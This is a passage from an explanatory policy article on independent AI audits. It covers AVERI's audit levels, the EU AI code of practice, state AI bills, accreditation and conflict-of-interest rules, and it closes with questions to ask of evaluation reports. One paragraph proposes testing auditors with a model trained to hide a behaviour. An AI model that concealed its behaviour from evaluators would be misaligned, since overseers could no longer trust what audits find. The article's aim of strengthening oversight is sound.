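Apart from its pilot on a Google model, AVERI has so far mainly worked on defining what a good audit is. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who works there, led the paper on the levels. An organisation whose main business isn't audits is useful for this work, because one that sells them has a reason to write standards it already meets. AVERI's proposals are still only recommendations, and a developer or evaluator can claim a level without anybody checking.

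### What laws and accords ask for

A law could settle who may audit a developer, who chooses the auditor and who reads the report. The rules of 2025 and 2026 settle these questions unevenly.

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security, and agrees to protect confidential information. The developer appoints the evaluator and passes any available report to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one.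 Because evaluators are in short supply, some developers may find it easy to report a failed search.

Of California's two 2026 laws, AB 1405 creates the registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 takes up Fathom's idea of licensed verification organisations. In Fathom's model, the developer chooses among the licensed organisations and might prefer the most lenient, so the government has to be willing to withdraw licences. Registration is much weaker evidence of competence than a licence. It helps clients find an auditor, but unless the state tests applicants, it shows little more than that the auditor signed up.

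Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. This would give evaluators time to hire staff and a more predictable source of work. But a developer may release several models and change their safeguards many times between audits. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse when something it depends on changes. An annual report could come close to this by listing the models and safeguards it covers and the changes that would make it outdated.

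The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for external auditors. A founder can't count on work from it or from the FRONTIER Act, because the Accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and the Act is only a proposal.

The risks these rules cover matter as much as the auditors' qualifications. According to Brundage and colleagues, two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence. The EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company complies with the state laws without checking how its chatbot treats vulnerable users.

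### Whether accreditation would help

Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that accreditation is the first thing he would build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A large company that needs an evaluator usually calls one of a few well-known names. Accreditation could therefore help a good small evaluator that nobody has heard of. (Fathom campaigns for government-approved evaluators, so it has an interest in this argument.)

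But the rules could also exclude such an evaluator. In other professions, a client often becomes a concern under independence rules once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with five developers as equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each and exceed either limit. The organisation in the earlier example gets 40% from one developer ($1.6 million of its $4 million). Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. Fixed costs are a similar problem for small evaluators. If accreditation cost $100,000 a year, it would take 2.5% of a $4 million budget but 10% of a $1 million one.

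It is also unclear what the accrediting body would test. Brown describes the field as "the Wild West", with no firm standard for how much testing is sufficient. Without such a standard, an accreditor might check paperwork instead, which large consultancies are good at producing. Policies and certificates wouldn't show METR's ability to notice an unanswered survey question.

Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialties. A team of four with expertise in Swahili-language fraud could then qualify for only that work, or contribute to a larger audit as a subcontractor to a lead auditor who took responsibility for all of it. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. The evaluators it oversees should probably not run this body, though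 it will need people who understand their work.

The best test would be practical, like those in which medical laboratories analyse samples whose contents they don't know in advance. An accreditor could give each AI evaluator a model trained to hide a particular behaviour, along with 5,000 transcripts and two contradictory company documents, and see what the evaluator found and reported. This would be cheaper for a small evaluator than years of paperwork. Passing wouldn't prove that an evaluator would be as candid about a paying client, so the conflict-of-interest rules would still be necessary. Accreditation would probably raise quality if it included a test like this, but it would mostly protect firms that already have clients if it only certified good paperwork.

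### Questions to ask of any evaluation report

Few reports will answer all of these questions. Readers can ask the evaluator any that are left unanswered, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

To judge whether the evaluators could have found the problem:

1. Who on the team has experience of this particular risk, and which claims could nobody on the team judge?
2. Did they examine the versions that people actually use, including those used only inside the company?
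3. Which important facts did they check against records, and which did they accept from the developer?
4. Has this method ever caught a problem of the same kind, either a real one or one that somebody planted?
5. Does the conclusion apply to one model, to one claim or to the whole company?
6. What change to the model or its safeguards would make the conclusion out of date?

To judge whether they would have reported it:

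7. What share of the evaluator's income comes from this developer, and what does it receive for free?
8. Did anyone who worked on the report own shares in the developer, come from it recently or discuss a job there?
9. Who could delay, change or block the report, and did they use that power?
10. What did the developer refuse to show, and did the evaluator become less confident as a result?
11. Has the evaluator ever published something that this developer would have preferred to keep quiet?
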